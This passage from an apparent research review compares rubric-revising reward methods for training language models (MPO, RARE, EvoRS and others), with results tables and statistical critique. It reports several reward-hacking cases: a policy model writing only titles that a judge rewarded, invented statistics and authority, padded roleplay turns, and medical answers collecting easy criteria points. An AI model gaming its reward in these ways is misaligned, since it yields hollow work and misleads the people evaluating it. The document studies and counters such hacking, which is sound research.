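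These results support the idea behind MPO that a rubric should suit the policy model's current abilities, since a rubric that is useful late in training may work poorly at the start. But each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

### Self-monitoring with two models

In MPO, the meta-reward model does the monitoring and the reward model only applies the new prompts it receives, although Kim and colleagues present the method as a way to give the reward model metacognition. When the two are different models, the arrangement is more like supervision or peer review. Buckley and colleagues regard evaluative thinking as something individuals do, although they recommend learning it with colleagues who review each other's work.

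Two of the four essay runs used the same model as reward model and meta-reward model, so the model reviewed its own scores. In every run, from the second revision onward, the meta-reward model also criticised a rubric it had written itself, although its instructions attributed the rubric to the junior instructor. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is a more literal case of self-monitoring, since one model writes the responses, judges them and evaluates those judgments.

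Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, call metacognition intrinsic when the AI system makes the decisions that shape its own learning, and extrinsic when people fix the procedure in advance. MPO is mostly extrinsic because people chose the schedule, the random sampling, the three stages and their instructions, and the meta-reward model determines only what goes into the rubric.

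Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed procedures can become less effective as a model's abilities change. MPO's schedule may be an example, since it required a revision every ten batches long after the revisions had become minor. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting the schedule during training.

The experiments don't test monitoring or control in the stricter sense. A meta-reward model told to look for inflated scores might criticise correct scores as often as wrong ones.

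The same model might also do well if it rewrote the starting prompt 40 times without seeing any essays or scores, because a language model could easily list the six criteria from the first revision without reading an essay. The details about ballots and CEMEX show that the sampled answers influenced the rubrics, but not that the rubrics improved as a result.

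## Expert, searched and self-revised prompts compared in training

To find out whether MPO's changing rubric trains better models than a fixed prompt, Kim and colleagues trained copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to write argumentative essays with four different reward prompts:

| Prompt | Origin | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The short prompt that MPO starts from | One score from 0 to 5 |
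| Expert | A guide for grading school essays, taken from a 2012 contest on automated essay scoring | Ideas, organisation, style and voice from 1 to 6, language conventions from 1 to 4 |
| AutoPrompt | A search with Levi and colleagues' tool, using GPT-4o | One score from 0 to 5 |
| MPO | The basic prompt, which a 72B meta-reward model rewrote 40 times during training | Several criteria, with a growing total |

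The essay instructions came from English proficiency exams, a persuasion corpus and Change My View, a Reddit forum where people defend their opinions. After training, each model wrote essays for 4,096 new instructions, and GPT-4o chose the better essay in thousands of pairs. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings.

### Ratings on essays

Kim and colleagues ran the whole comparison with two sizes of reward model. The win rates in the table are predictions, calculated with the Elo formula, of how often GPT-4o would prefer the MPO model's essay to the other model's.

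| Prompt | Rating, 32B reward model | MPO's win rate | Rating, 72B reward model | MPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 1168 | | 1244 | |
| Expert | 1084 | 62% | 706 | 96% |
| Basic | 984 | 74% | 1111 | 68% |
| AutoPrompt | 970 | 76% | 1050 | 75% |
| No training | 794 | 90% | 889 | 89% |

With the 32B reward model, for example, MPO leads the expert prompt by 84 points, so its win rate is

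$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-84/400}} \approx 0.62$$

This lead is moderate, since GPT-4o would still pick the expert-prompt model's essay in about 38 of 100 essay pairs.

Ratings in different columns aren't comparable. Each column averages 1,000, so the low 706 pushes up every other rating in its column. MPO's 1,244 therefore doesn't show that the larger reward model improved MPO by 76 points. In two other comparisons that included both MPO models, the gaps were 32 and 25 points.

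The expert prompt was clearly the best fixed prompt with the 32B reward model. AutoPrompt did slightly worse than the basic prompt with that model and 61 points worse with the 72B model. The search seems to have produced a prompt suited to the wrong kind of writing. It reserves the top score for essays with "exceptional creativity" and an engaging narrative, and lists strong imagery and evocative language as marks of a 5. Those are good qualities in a story, but the task was to argue a claim. The result is therefore weak evidence against prompt search in general.

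### The model that wrote only titles

The policy model that scored 706 often wrote only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility". The 72B reward model, using the expert prompt, often gave such answers 4 or 5 out of 5, so training made them more common. The trained model scored 183 points lower than the untrained one. With that gap, it should still beat the untrained model about a quarter of the time, so presumably some of its answers were real essays.

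The expert prompt already had two rules against this. Under "Ideas and Content", the lowest score is for writing that may be too brief to establish a focus. A note at the end allows at most 2 points for a paper of two or three sentences, and a title is shorter than that. The reward model didn't apply either rule, much as judges didn't follow MT-Bench's instruction about length. Another warning in the prompt might also have failed, but a simple program that gives zero to very short answers would have worked.

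The grading guide's scales may have made things worse. The guide has five separate scores with different maximums, while the reward was a single score out of 5. The published version has no rule for combining the five scores, so the reward model may have based its score on a general impression.

Writing only a title is also an easy trick for a policy model to learn, because many essays begin with one and the model only has to stop early. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that the first trick to take over is usually one the policy model already produces fairly often and the judge often accepts.

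Kim and colleagues repeated the run twice with the same random seed, and it failed both times. The repeats show that the failure wasn't a passing technical fault, but they don't show how often it would happen with other seeds. The same prompt caused no collapse with the 32B reward model, so a prompt that works with one reward model can fail badly with another, even a larger one from the same family.

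### A prompt refined over 60 training runs

In an earlier project, researchers refined another essay prompt by hand over more than 60 training runs with the same policy model. They changed it when the model found a way to exploit it, and adjusted the criteria to bring the scores closer to human ones. The final version scores flow, organisation and balance from 0 to 5 each. It also calls for lower scores when an essay is unfinished or contains program code, nonsense words or a lot of non-English text. These penalties probably reflect tricks the model had used.

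MPO did better with both reward models, using one training run for each. GPT-4o compared all four models with one another this time, so all the ratings are comparable:

| Reward model | MPO | Hand-refined prompt | MPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 1039 | 894 | 70% |
| 72B | 1064 | 1003 | 59% |

The two prompts reward different things, which may account for part of the gap. The hand-refined prompt is about structure and has no criterion for evidence or counterarguments. MPO's rubrics added both, and they probably affect GPT-4o's choice of the better argumentative essay. The saving in human work is a more secure result than the exact lead, because the hand-refined prompt took over 60 training runs to write and MPO would have saved that work even if the two prompts had tied.

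The hand-refined prompt and the contest guide were not compared directly, but each was compared with MPO. With the 32B reward model, the hand-refined prompt was 145 points behind MPO and the contest guide was 84 behind. With the 72B model, the hand-refined prompt was 61 points behind, and the run with the contest guide collapsed. The 60 runs may have done more to protect against tricks than to improve the essays, but this is only a guess because there was just one run per prompt and reward model.

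Kim and colleagues report fixed-prompt results for eight combinations of prompt and reward model, including those with the hand-refined prompt. One of the eight collapsed, and none of the four MPO runs did. If MPO also had a one-in-eight risk of collapse, all four runs would avoid it 59% of the time, so the count alone is little evidence that MPO is safer. MPO runs that had begun to produce bare titles later recovered, which is somewhat better evidence.

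### Other explanations for MPO's lead

MPO beat all four fixed prompts with both reward models. The MPO runs differed from the others in several ways, so this result doesn't establish that revising the criteria caused the lead.

**Larger rewards.** The basic prompt gives at most 5 points, while one of MPO's final rubrics gives up to 125. Kim and colleagues trained on the raw points because they thought larger differences would make training more effective. The fixed prompts didn't get this help. PPO training of language models also usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $r$ is the score, $D$ is the distance from the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, multiplying the score by 25 gives

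$$25r - \beta D = 25\left(r - \frac{\beta}{25} D\right)$$

This has the same optimum as keeping the old score and dividing the penalty by 25. An MPO model could therefore change more during training even if its rubric was no better. Training with the basic prompt and multiplying its scores by the same growing factor would show how much this matters.

**A larger reviewer.** In the 32B column, MPO had the help of a 72B meta-reward model, while the fixed prompts had only the 32B reward model. Kim and colleagues also tested every pairing of the two sizes:

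| | 32B meta-reward model | 72B meta-reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 32B reward model | 973 | 1005 |
| 72B reward model | 985 | 1037 |

They conclude that the size of the reward model mattered most, but the ratings rose more with the size of the meta-reward model. A larger meta-reward model added 32 or 52 points, while a larger reward model added 12 or 32. Without the larger meta-reward model, MPO's rating of 1168 would fall to about 1136. That is still 52 points above the expert prompt, or a win rate of 57%, so the meta-reward model's size explains only part of MPO's lead.

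GPT-4o judged all the essays, without human graders. It had also helped to write the AutoPrompt prompt, which could bias it towards essays from the model trained with that prompt. AutoPrompt still did badly on essays, so any such bias wasn't strong enough to change the result. The judging could also be biased towards MPO over the expert prompt, because language models wrote MPO's rubrics and a language model chose the winners, and these models may have similar preferences that teachers don't share. Testing for this bias would require human graders.

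The researchers report standard deviations of 5 to 17 points for the main ratings, which they got by repeating the comparisons between the same trained models. These figures cover variation in which essays were paired and how GPT-4o judged them, but not how much a model would change if it were trained again, so they can make the gaps look more secure than they are. The eight wins over fixed prompts involve only two MPO runs. MPO's lead over AutoPrompt, more than 190 points with both reward models, would probably remain if the models were trained again. Its leads of 84 points over the expert prompt and 61 over the hand-refined one are less certain.

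### Bill summaries, ethical verdicts and mathematics

Kim and colleagues also compared the basic prompt, AutoPrompt and MPO on three other tasks, which had no expert prompt. They used a 32B model as both the reward model and the meta-reward model, which removed the advantage of a larger reviewer.

| Prompt | Bills: ROUGE-1 | Bills: ROUGE-2 | Bills: Elo | Ethical verdicts | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
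| No training | 41.9 | 20.8 | 819 | 33.8% | 17.9% |
| Basic | 46.0 | 23.6 | 953 | 63.8% | 48.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 45.9 | 22.0 | 1149 | 58.7% | 49.3% |
| MPO | 48.0 | 25.0 | 1079 | 68.6% | 50.4% |

**Bill summaries.** ROUGE measures how much of a summary's wording matches one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. MPO had the best ROUGE scores, but GPT-4o preferred AutoPrompt's summaries. The 70-point gap corresponds to a 60% win rate for AutoPrompt.

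Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favour summaries from a model trained with a rubric that GPT-4o helped to write, and add that this needs testing. But the same judge ranked AutoPrompt below the basic prompt on essays, which would be odd if it had this preference. ROUGE may also favour MPO, whose final rubric lists details to include, such as a bill's short title, definitions and effective date. A summary that contains them all may match more of the wording of the human-written summary without being easier to read or more accurate. The task has no clear winner because neither measure is a human judgment of quality.

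**Ethical verdicts.** The anecdotes come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The policy model reasons about the case and gives a verdict. The reward model scored the quality of the reasoning and was not given the community's verdict. MPO beat the basic prompt by almost five points on 4,736 anecdotes, a gap too large to attribute to the choice of test cases.

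But a model can score well here without any ethical insight. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *SCRUPLES*, the source of the anecdotes, report that 63% of individual votes cleared the author. The majority verdicts are even more one-sided. Their simplest baseline ignores the text and always picks the most common of five verdicts, that someone else was in the wrong. Its F1, averaged over the five verdicts, was 0.161 on the test set. Since it scores zero on the four verdicts it never picks, its F1 on the common one must be 5 × 0.161, or 0.805. If that verdict applies to a share $p$ of the anecdotes, always choosing it gives

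$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p} = 0.805, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.67$$

A model that judged every author not to be in the wrong would therefore be right about 67% of the time, plus the share of cases in which nobody was in the wrong. Kim and colleagues used a somewhat different test sample, but MPO's 68.6% is probably no better than this baseline.

MPO's rubric may even have taught the policy model to give the common verdict. After 20 revisions, the example for every score from 0 to 5 ends with the verdict "right", and many of the score descriptions include it too. This could easily lead a reward model to favor answers that clear the author of the anecdote. After the first revision, all the examples had ended with "wrong", so the change seems to be due to chance in which anecdotes the meta-reward model sampled. Balanced accuracy would show whether the policy model had learned to tell the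 cases apart.

**Mathematics.** On MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, the MPO model solved 2,547 of 5,056 problems and the AutoPrompt model 2,492. The difference is 55 problems, or 1.09 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.504 \times 0.496}{5056} + \frac{0.493 \times 0.507}{5056}} \approx 0.0099$$

or 0.99 points. MPO's lead is thus about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time. Because both models faced the same problems, the true standard error is probably a little smaller, but it leaves out the luck of training.

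Training with any of the prompts raised accuracy from 17.9% to about 49%, which was nearly all of the improvement. The prompt also had less influence here because half the rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right. Another weakness is that one of MPO's final guidelines explains what the feedback in "Evaluation Case #1" should have been for a student who used similar triangles, but the reward model has no access to that case when it grades a different problem.

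### A later test on video scripts

Kim and colleagues posted their paper in April 2025, and later work on changing rubrics doesn't always compare itself with MPO. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), for instance, uses three other methods in which the rubric and the policy model change together. One team has tested an adapted version of MPO on a new task. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to write video scripts from short creative requests. Qwen3.7-Plus supplied the rewards, and GPT-5.4 revised the rubrics. GPT-5.4 also graded the final scripts on twelve fixed qualities, such as causal logic and pacing. The scores are out of 100 and average four training runs:

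| Rubric used in training | 2D animation | 3D and stop-motion | Live action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.5 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| Fixed, shared by all requests | 75.4 | 74.4 | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| MPO | 72.7 | 73.9 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| RARE, shared by all requests | 76.3 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| Fixed, one for each request | 74.7 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| RARE, one for each request | 78.3 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 75.8 |

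MPO was better than no training but 1.2 points worse than a fixed shared rubric. Most of that gap came from 2D animation, and the two were almost equal in live action. On essays, by contrast, MPO had beaten every fixed prompt.

The quality of the fixed rubric probably explains much of the difference. Kim and colleagues' basic prompt was a few sentences long. To write the fixed rubric for the scripts, GPT-5.4 compared eight attempts by the untrained model at each request, wrote criteria based on how they differed, and condensed these into six shared criteria. That rubric already drew on the kind of evidence that MPO collects during training. Since most of the useful changes to the essay rubrics came early, MPO may help mainly by replacing a poor prompt with a reasonable one, and may add little to a rubric that is already good.

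The training algorithm may matter too. Tian and colleagues used GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Multiplying every score by 25 therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, so a growing score range can't strengthen training as it could with PPO. If larger rewards produced part of MPO's lead on essays, that part would disappear with GRPO. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because much else changed too.

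The test may also be somewhat unfair to MPO, which had only five revisions, compared with 40 for the essays. The people who adapted it were developing a competing method, so they had less reason to look for its best settings.

Tian and colleagues' own method, RARE, improved on a fixed shared rubric by 1.1 points with the same number of revisions as MPO. RARE keeps the number of criteria and their maximum points fixed. At each revision, GPT-5.4 makes easy criteria stricter and turns overly difficult ones into simpler requirements that a judge can observe. The reward model then rescores at least 12 recent scripts with the new rubric, and the program rejects the revision if all the scripts get the same score or if the average score moves too far. These checks stop a revision from making the rubric useless or suddenly much harsher, but they don't show that the new scores are more accurate.

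The researchers also measured the effect of a single rubric revision, which Kim and colleagues' experiments don't isolate. They copied a partly trained model and continued training one copy with the old rubric and the other with the new one, changing nothing else. After 20 steps, the copy with the new rubric was 0.79 points ahead on average, and it led for all three kinds of video. They ran only one such pair for each kind of video, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

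RARE worked best with a separate rubric for each request. In this version, GPT-5.4 may replace a criterion only when all eight scripts in a group get full marks on it. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it can't affect the advantages. Criteria on which the scripts still score differently are kept. In MPO, by contrast, the meta-reward model rewrites the whole rubric and can drop a criterion that was still useful.

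Replacement criteria that penalised a flaw worked better than ones that rewarded a good quality, with an average score of 75.8 compared with 74.0. In one example, every script included all the elements the request called for, so GPT-5.4 replaced that check with one for whether the plot explained its supernatural events. On the new check, some scripts still got full marks and another got zero.

Tian and colleagues also had five doctoral students in computer science compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote which. The majority preferred the script from the flaw-based version of RARE in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, with no winner in the other nine.

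## EvoRS: revising the whole reward system during training

Online Rubrics, RLER and EvoRubrics also change the criteria while the policy model trains. They find new criteria in different ways, but all three keep a fixed rule for turning the judge's verdicts into a reward. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises that rule as well.

### Three sources of new criteria

**Comparing two versions of the model.** *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with criteria that people wrote for each question. In the paper's example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives full marks for mentioning that limewater turns milky, even if the answer adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. To find what the rubric misses, Online Rubrics pairs answers from the current policy model with answers from an earlier version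 at each training step. OpenAI's o3-mini examines eight pairs per question, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human ones.

**Comparing answers to one question.** In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search the web and write research reports. Their method, RLER (reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics), starts with criteria that a model writes after a web search on the question. During training, GPT-4.1 reads several of the trained model's current answers to the same question, along with the search results behind them. It writes positive criteria for strengths the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones for tricks such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The method then keeps the new criteria whose scores vary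 most between answers.

**Training the rubric writer.** Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trained one model in two roles, with a small set of extra weights for each. In one role it answers health questions, and in the other it writes rubrics. For each question it produces four answers and four rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward is the average of four measures:

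- how widely it spreads the answers' scores
- how varied its criteria are
- how similar it is to an expert's rubric
- how much the answers improve, by the expert's standard, when the model revises them using the new rubric

These measures don't prevent serious mistakes. One published rubric on the emergency signs of a swollen throat deducts 7 points for listing specific signs and 6 for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care, although the user needs both. A criterion that deducts points where it should add them can spread the scores as widely as a correct one. On RubricBench, the 4-billion-parameter model's rubrics led to the right choice in 51.9% of pairs after this training, up from 48.9%.

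*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* describes a later method of this kind, in which the criteria at least became easier to check during training. The share of criteria that only named a quality fell from 20.9% to 9.9%.

### Why a new criterion may not be enough

A reward depends on the scoring rule as well as the criteria. The judge can grade each criterion on a scale, check off requirements, or deduct points for faults, and the same answer may score well under one rule and badly under another.

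EvoRS represents the reward system as a graph. Each scoring node contains criteria and a rule for scoring them. Other nodes combine the results, for example by averaging or multiplying them. In the writing experiment, the graph began with a single node, in which the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, graded six qualities, such as specificity and originality, from 0 to 1 each. The average was the reward.

Suppose the policy model learns to fill its essays with invented statistics. One such essay gets 0.8 for each of the six qualities because the numbers look expert, while a plainer, honest essay gets 0.7. The obvious repair is a seventh criterion for well-supported claims. If the judge gives the first essay 0.4 for this and the second 0.8, the new averages are

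$$\frac{6 \times 0.8 + 0.4}{7} \approx 0.74 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{6 \times 0.7 + 0.8}{7} \approx 0.71$$

The essay with invented statistics still wins. Now suppose that a separate node looks only for such faults. It starts at 1, deducts points for each fault, and multiplies the original average:

$$r = h_{\text{base}} \times h_{\text{penalty}}$$

If the invented statistics reduce the penalty score to 0.4 and the honest essay keeps its 1, the rewards are 0.32 and 0.70.

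Li and colleagues found a similar difference in real scores. They took 20 answers that used invented details to seem authoritative and scored them under three rules. The average was 0.71 with graded scores, 0.96 with a checklist and 0.42 with deductions. The checklist probably did worst because these answers contained everything the request asked for.

In the example, the honest essay would also come out ahead without multiplication if the seventh criterion had more than 1.5 times the weight of the others. An evaluation prompt could also tell the judge to cap the score of any essay with invented facts. But a judge can ignore a cap, as one did when it gave bare titles 4 or 5 points, whereas a program always carries out the multiplication. With either a cap or multiplication, the judge still has to notice that the statistics are invented.

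### Diagnosis, repair and replay

Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 reviews the reward system. It doesn't score answers itself. Each review has five stages:

1. **Diagnosis.** GPT-5.4 reads recent answers and the scores from each node. It looks for answers that get high rewards without deserving them, new kinds of answer that the criteria don't cover, and rewards too similar to teach the policy model anything. It also looks for the cause. When all the answers to a request score about the same, the criteria may be too general, or the grades may be bunched near the top of the scale.
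2. **Candidate repairs.** It proposes several small edits, such as rewording a criterion, adding a penalty node or changing a weight.
3. **Replay.** The current system and every candidate score the same recent answers. In one review, these were 48 answers to 12 requests, which included low-scoring, high-scoring, widely varying and random groups.
4. **Selection.** The program rejects a candidate that fails to run on any case, lowers any of six reliability measures by 0.05 or more, or leaves the scores too close together. Of the remaining candidates, the system adopts the one that best repairs the diagnosed fault without changing how it treats good answers.
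5. **Rejection.** If no candidate improves on the current system, nothing changes. The outcome goes into a memory that GPT-5.4 consults in later reviews.

In the writing run, GPT-5.4 found that answers with unfilled placeholders and visible word-count tags were still getting high rewards, so it added a penalty node at step 15. At step 50, it proposed a harsher penalty for padding, but the replay showed that this would bring the scores for answers to the same request closer together, so EvoRS kept the old reward system. At step 60, EvoRS also rejected a penalty for mixing writing systems because it penalized acceptable technical text.

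Replay shows whether a candidate has the intended effect on the rewards, but not whether people would agree with the change, because it has no correct scores to compare with. If GPT-5.4 mistakes a good style for padding, replay will confirm that the new penalty lowers the scores of essays in that style. MetaRubric has a stricter test, because Fan and Yoon check each revision against reference judgments.

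After training, Li and colleagues compared the rewards with independent rankings. Three models ranked the answers in 480 groups without seeing the rewards, and at most checkpoints EvoRS's rewards agreed with these rankings more closely than the other methods' did. However, one of the three models was GPT-5.4, which had also designed the reward system. People also ranked 20 groups and agreed with the models on 71% of pairs.

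### Results in writing and roleplay

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with each method, using the same training data and the same judge. In roleplay, the model plays a character in a long conversation. Three stronger models then graded about 1,000 pieces of writing and 200 conversations per method, on scales from 0 to 100. The hacking rates are the share of written answers, or of character turns in roleplay, that contain certain tricks:

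| Reward system | Writing score | Writing hacking rate | Roleplay score | Roleplay hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric for all requests | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric for each request | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| RLER | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| OpenRS, which writes criteria for each pair of answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
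| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

In writing, the tricks were inventing authority, claiming to have met the requirements, and focusing on one visible quality at the expense of the rest. In roleplay, the trick was padding a turn with generic drama. The researchers chose these categories from the untrained model's answers and didn't show them to GPT-5.4 during training.

In roleplay, every method except EvoRS made the model worse overall. With a fixed rubric for each request, the model became more faithful to its character but less humanlike, and its stories got worse. Counts of repeated text, which don't depend on a judge, support this result. Sentence repetition rose from 7.0% to 15.8% with the fixed rubrics and to 23.1% with RLER, but fell to 1.1% with EvoRS. EvoRS also scored higher than the fixed rubrics in 145 of 194 matched conversations.

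The differences in writing were much smaller. EvoRS averaged half a point higher than the fixed per-request rubrics. It scored higher on 502 requests and lower on 463, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a fifth of the time. Its gain over the untrained model was about three points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GLM-5.2 graded, but only 0.2 when GPT-5.6-Terra did. In writing, EvoRS's lower hacking rate is a clearer benefit than its higher score.

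The design of the roleplay test may have favoured EvoRS. For each of four qualities, the judge lists flaws and rates their severity. If $V$ is the total severity and $T$ is the number of character turns, the score is

$$100 - 5 \max\left(0,\; V - \frac{0.3\,T}{4}\right)$$

with a minimum of 0. A conversation with 20 turns and a total severity of 9.5 therefore scores 60. EvoRS can add deductions to its reward during training, which would make the reward more like this test. The fixed rubrics only gave graded scores, which are closer to how the writing test works.

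### What the ablations imply for prompt revision

Li and colleagues also trained versions of EvoRS with one part removed or restricted:

| Version | Writing score | Writing hacking rate | Roleplay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 |
| Revises only criteria | 56.6 | 6.0% | 61.2 |
| Final reward system from the start | 56.3 | 5.4% | 60.6 |
| No choice between candidates | 57.0 | 10.8% | 62.5 |
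| No right to reject updates | 56.8 | 5.4% | 63.9 |
| No memory of earlier reviews | 56.9 | 8.5% | 62.4 |

In roleplay, the version that revised only the criteria was barely better than the untrained model. It still had GPT-5.4 and replay, so a weaker reviewer doesn't explain the poor result. This suggests that methods that only add or reword criteria can miss most of the possible gain when the scoring rule is the problem. The finding applies less directly to MPO, whose prompt also sets the points for each criterion and describes what earns them.

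The paper doesn't show which changes to the scoring rule led to the improvement. The one roleplay repair it describes in detail changed only criteria. Many high-scoring replies were long and polished but didn't move the scene forward, so GPT-5.4 revised the criteria to favor clearer reactions to the latest turn and give less credit for decorative inner monologue.

On writing tasks, revising only the criteria kept about four-fifths of full EvoRS's gain, with slightly less reward hacking. So although the example of invented statistics comes from writing, this ablation provides no evidence that criteria alone are too weak to control such tricks.

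Using the final EvoRS system from the start of training gave slightly worse roleplay results than no training. A developer therefore can't assume that the last prompt from a self-revising run will work well as a fixed prompt in a new run. MetaRubric's final rubric had the same weakness. On writing tasks, the final EvoRS system led to less hacking than the full method but also a lower score, so it may have been better at preventing hacking than at teaching the model to write.

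Removing the ability to reject updates lowered the roleplay score by 1.8 points, which was still three points above the untrained model. This suggests that a method like MPO, which adopts every revision, loses some of its benefit by doing so, but not most of it. Removing either the choice between candidates or the memory lowered the score more, by over three points each.

A method that changes only the prompt could adopt all three safeguards without using a graph. It could write several new prompts, score the same recent answers with each, keep the old prompt if none is better, and record what happened.

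These comparisons are uncertain because the researchers estimated error by resampling test cases, not by repeating the training. The gaps of four to five points in roleplay are more credible than the order of the three safeguards. In writing, no version was more than 0.7 points behind the full method. The ablations don't test GPT-5.4 revising the system without seeing recent answers, so they don't show how much the diagnosis contributes.

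### Changing the scoring rule alone

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a cleaner test of the scoring rule, because the wording of the criteria did not change. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum of yes/no criteria. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-agreed criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

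With a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a missed decision. A reminder to drink water may add as much to the score as a correct judgment about whether to go to hospital, and is much easier to produce. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 cases to see how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

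They then sorted the same criteria into groups and gave points for a group only when the answer met every criterion in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the score of group $k$ is

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in k} q_i$$

One missed criterion makes the product zero. With this rule, mentioning the extra item no longer raised the reward, and training recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. The full method also cancels a group's points for certain faults, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the question-specific ones. Both scores were higher than the weighted sum's, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still far below the untrained model's.

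The scoring rule can also change during training while the criteria stay fixed. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a statistical method from exam design to combine verdicts according to how well each one separates the current answers. A prompt that only rewords criteria can't make this kind of adjustment. With Qwen3.5-4B, the method averaged 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO training across four benchmarks.

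### The earlier methods in their own papers

RLER's poor results in the EvoRS experiments differ from those in its own paper. There, removing the changing criteria cost up to two points on average across three benchmarks. Online Rubrics also did much better in its own paper than in a later comparison:

| Method | Who ran it | Test | Fixed criteria | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics | Rezaei and colleagues | AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
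| Online Rubrics | Ding and colleagues | HealthBench Hard, 4B model | 15.8 | 5.9 |
| Online Rubrics | Ding and colleagues | HealthBench Hard, 8B model | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| EvoRubrics | Ding and colleagues | HealthBench Hard, 4B model | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| EvoRubrics | Ding and colleagues | HealthBench Hard, 8B model | 20.5 | 23.0 |
| RLER | Li and colleagues | Roleplay | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS | Li and colleagues | Roleplay | 60.0 | 65.7 |

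There are also reasons for caution about the gains in the original papers. When AlpacaEval corrects for answer length, Online Rubrics' gain shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4. On expert questions, Online Rubrics raised the rubric score from 39.2 to 41.5. Comparing pairs of answers did help, since a version that drew criteria from single answers had a win rate of only 48.1% on AlpacaEval. Ding and colleagues ran each of their experiments once, and their method took 78% more training time than fixed rubrics.

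Li and colleagues had to adapt RLER to tasks it wasn't designed for. Shao and colleagues used web searches to write the initial criteria. In their test of fixed rubrics, criteria written with a search led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 without one. The adapted version bases its new criteria on the current answers. Training length may also matter, because the advantage of changing criteria grew over 2,500 steps in the original experiment, while the EvoRS comparison stopped after 120.

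EvoRS also had a stronger reviewer than RLER. GPT-5.4 revised EvoRS's reward system, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B wrote RLER's new criteria. This difference can't explain all of EvoRS's lead, because the roleplay score was only 61.2 when GPT-5.4 could revise only the criteria.

The short training also makes the small differences in writing scores harder to interpret. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fixed rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on the same writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6, compared with 54.9 to 56.5 in the EvoRS experiments. That training used different data and judges, but it also used about 154,000 answers, ten times as many as the EvoRS runs. The EvoRS runs may have ended before the model had learned all it could from fixed rubrics.

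Li and colleagues repeated the roleplay experiment with Qwen3-8B, the largest model they trained. EvoRS raised its score from 64.5 to 66.4, less than half the gain with the 4B model, while fixed rubrics for each request lowered it to 62.0. The gain from EvoRS was uneven across the four qualities. The model kept to its character and storyline better, but it became less humanlike and its stories got slightly worse.

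## RubricArmor and Rubric Dropout: making criteria harder to exploit

MPO and EvoRS rewrite the reward while the policy model trains. Developers can instead repair the rubric before training starts, or keep its wording and vary which criteria count at each step. The right option depends on whether the judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet or the criteria leave out something important.

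### Judge errors and missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the answers with the same rubrics. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the problem is the judge, because the criteria are identical. Frontier models also compared the trained and original models' answers without a rubric. If they prefer the trained model's answers when using the rubric but the original model's answers without it, the problem is the criteria.

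To measure judge errors, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of the new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If a model gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the first, the rate is 0.5.

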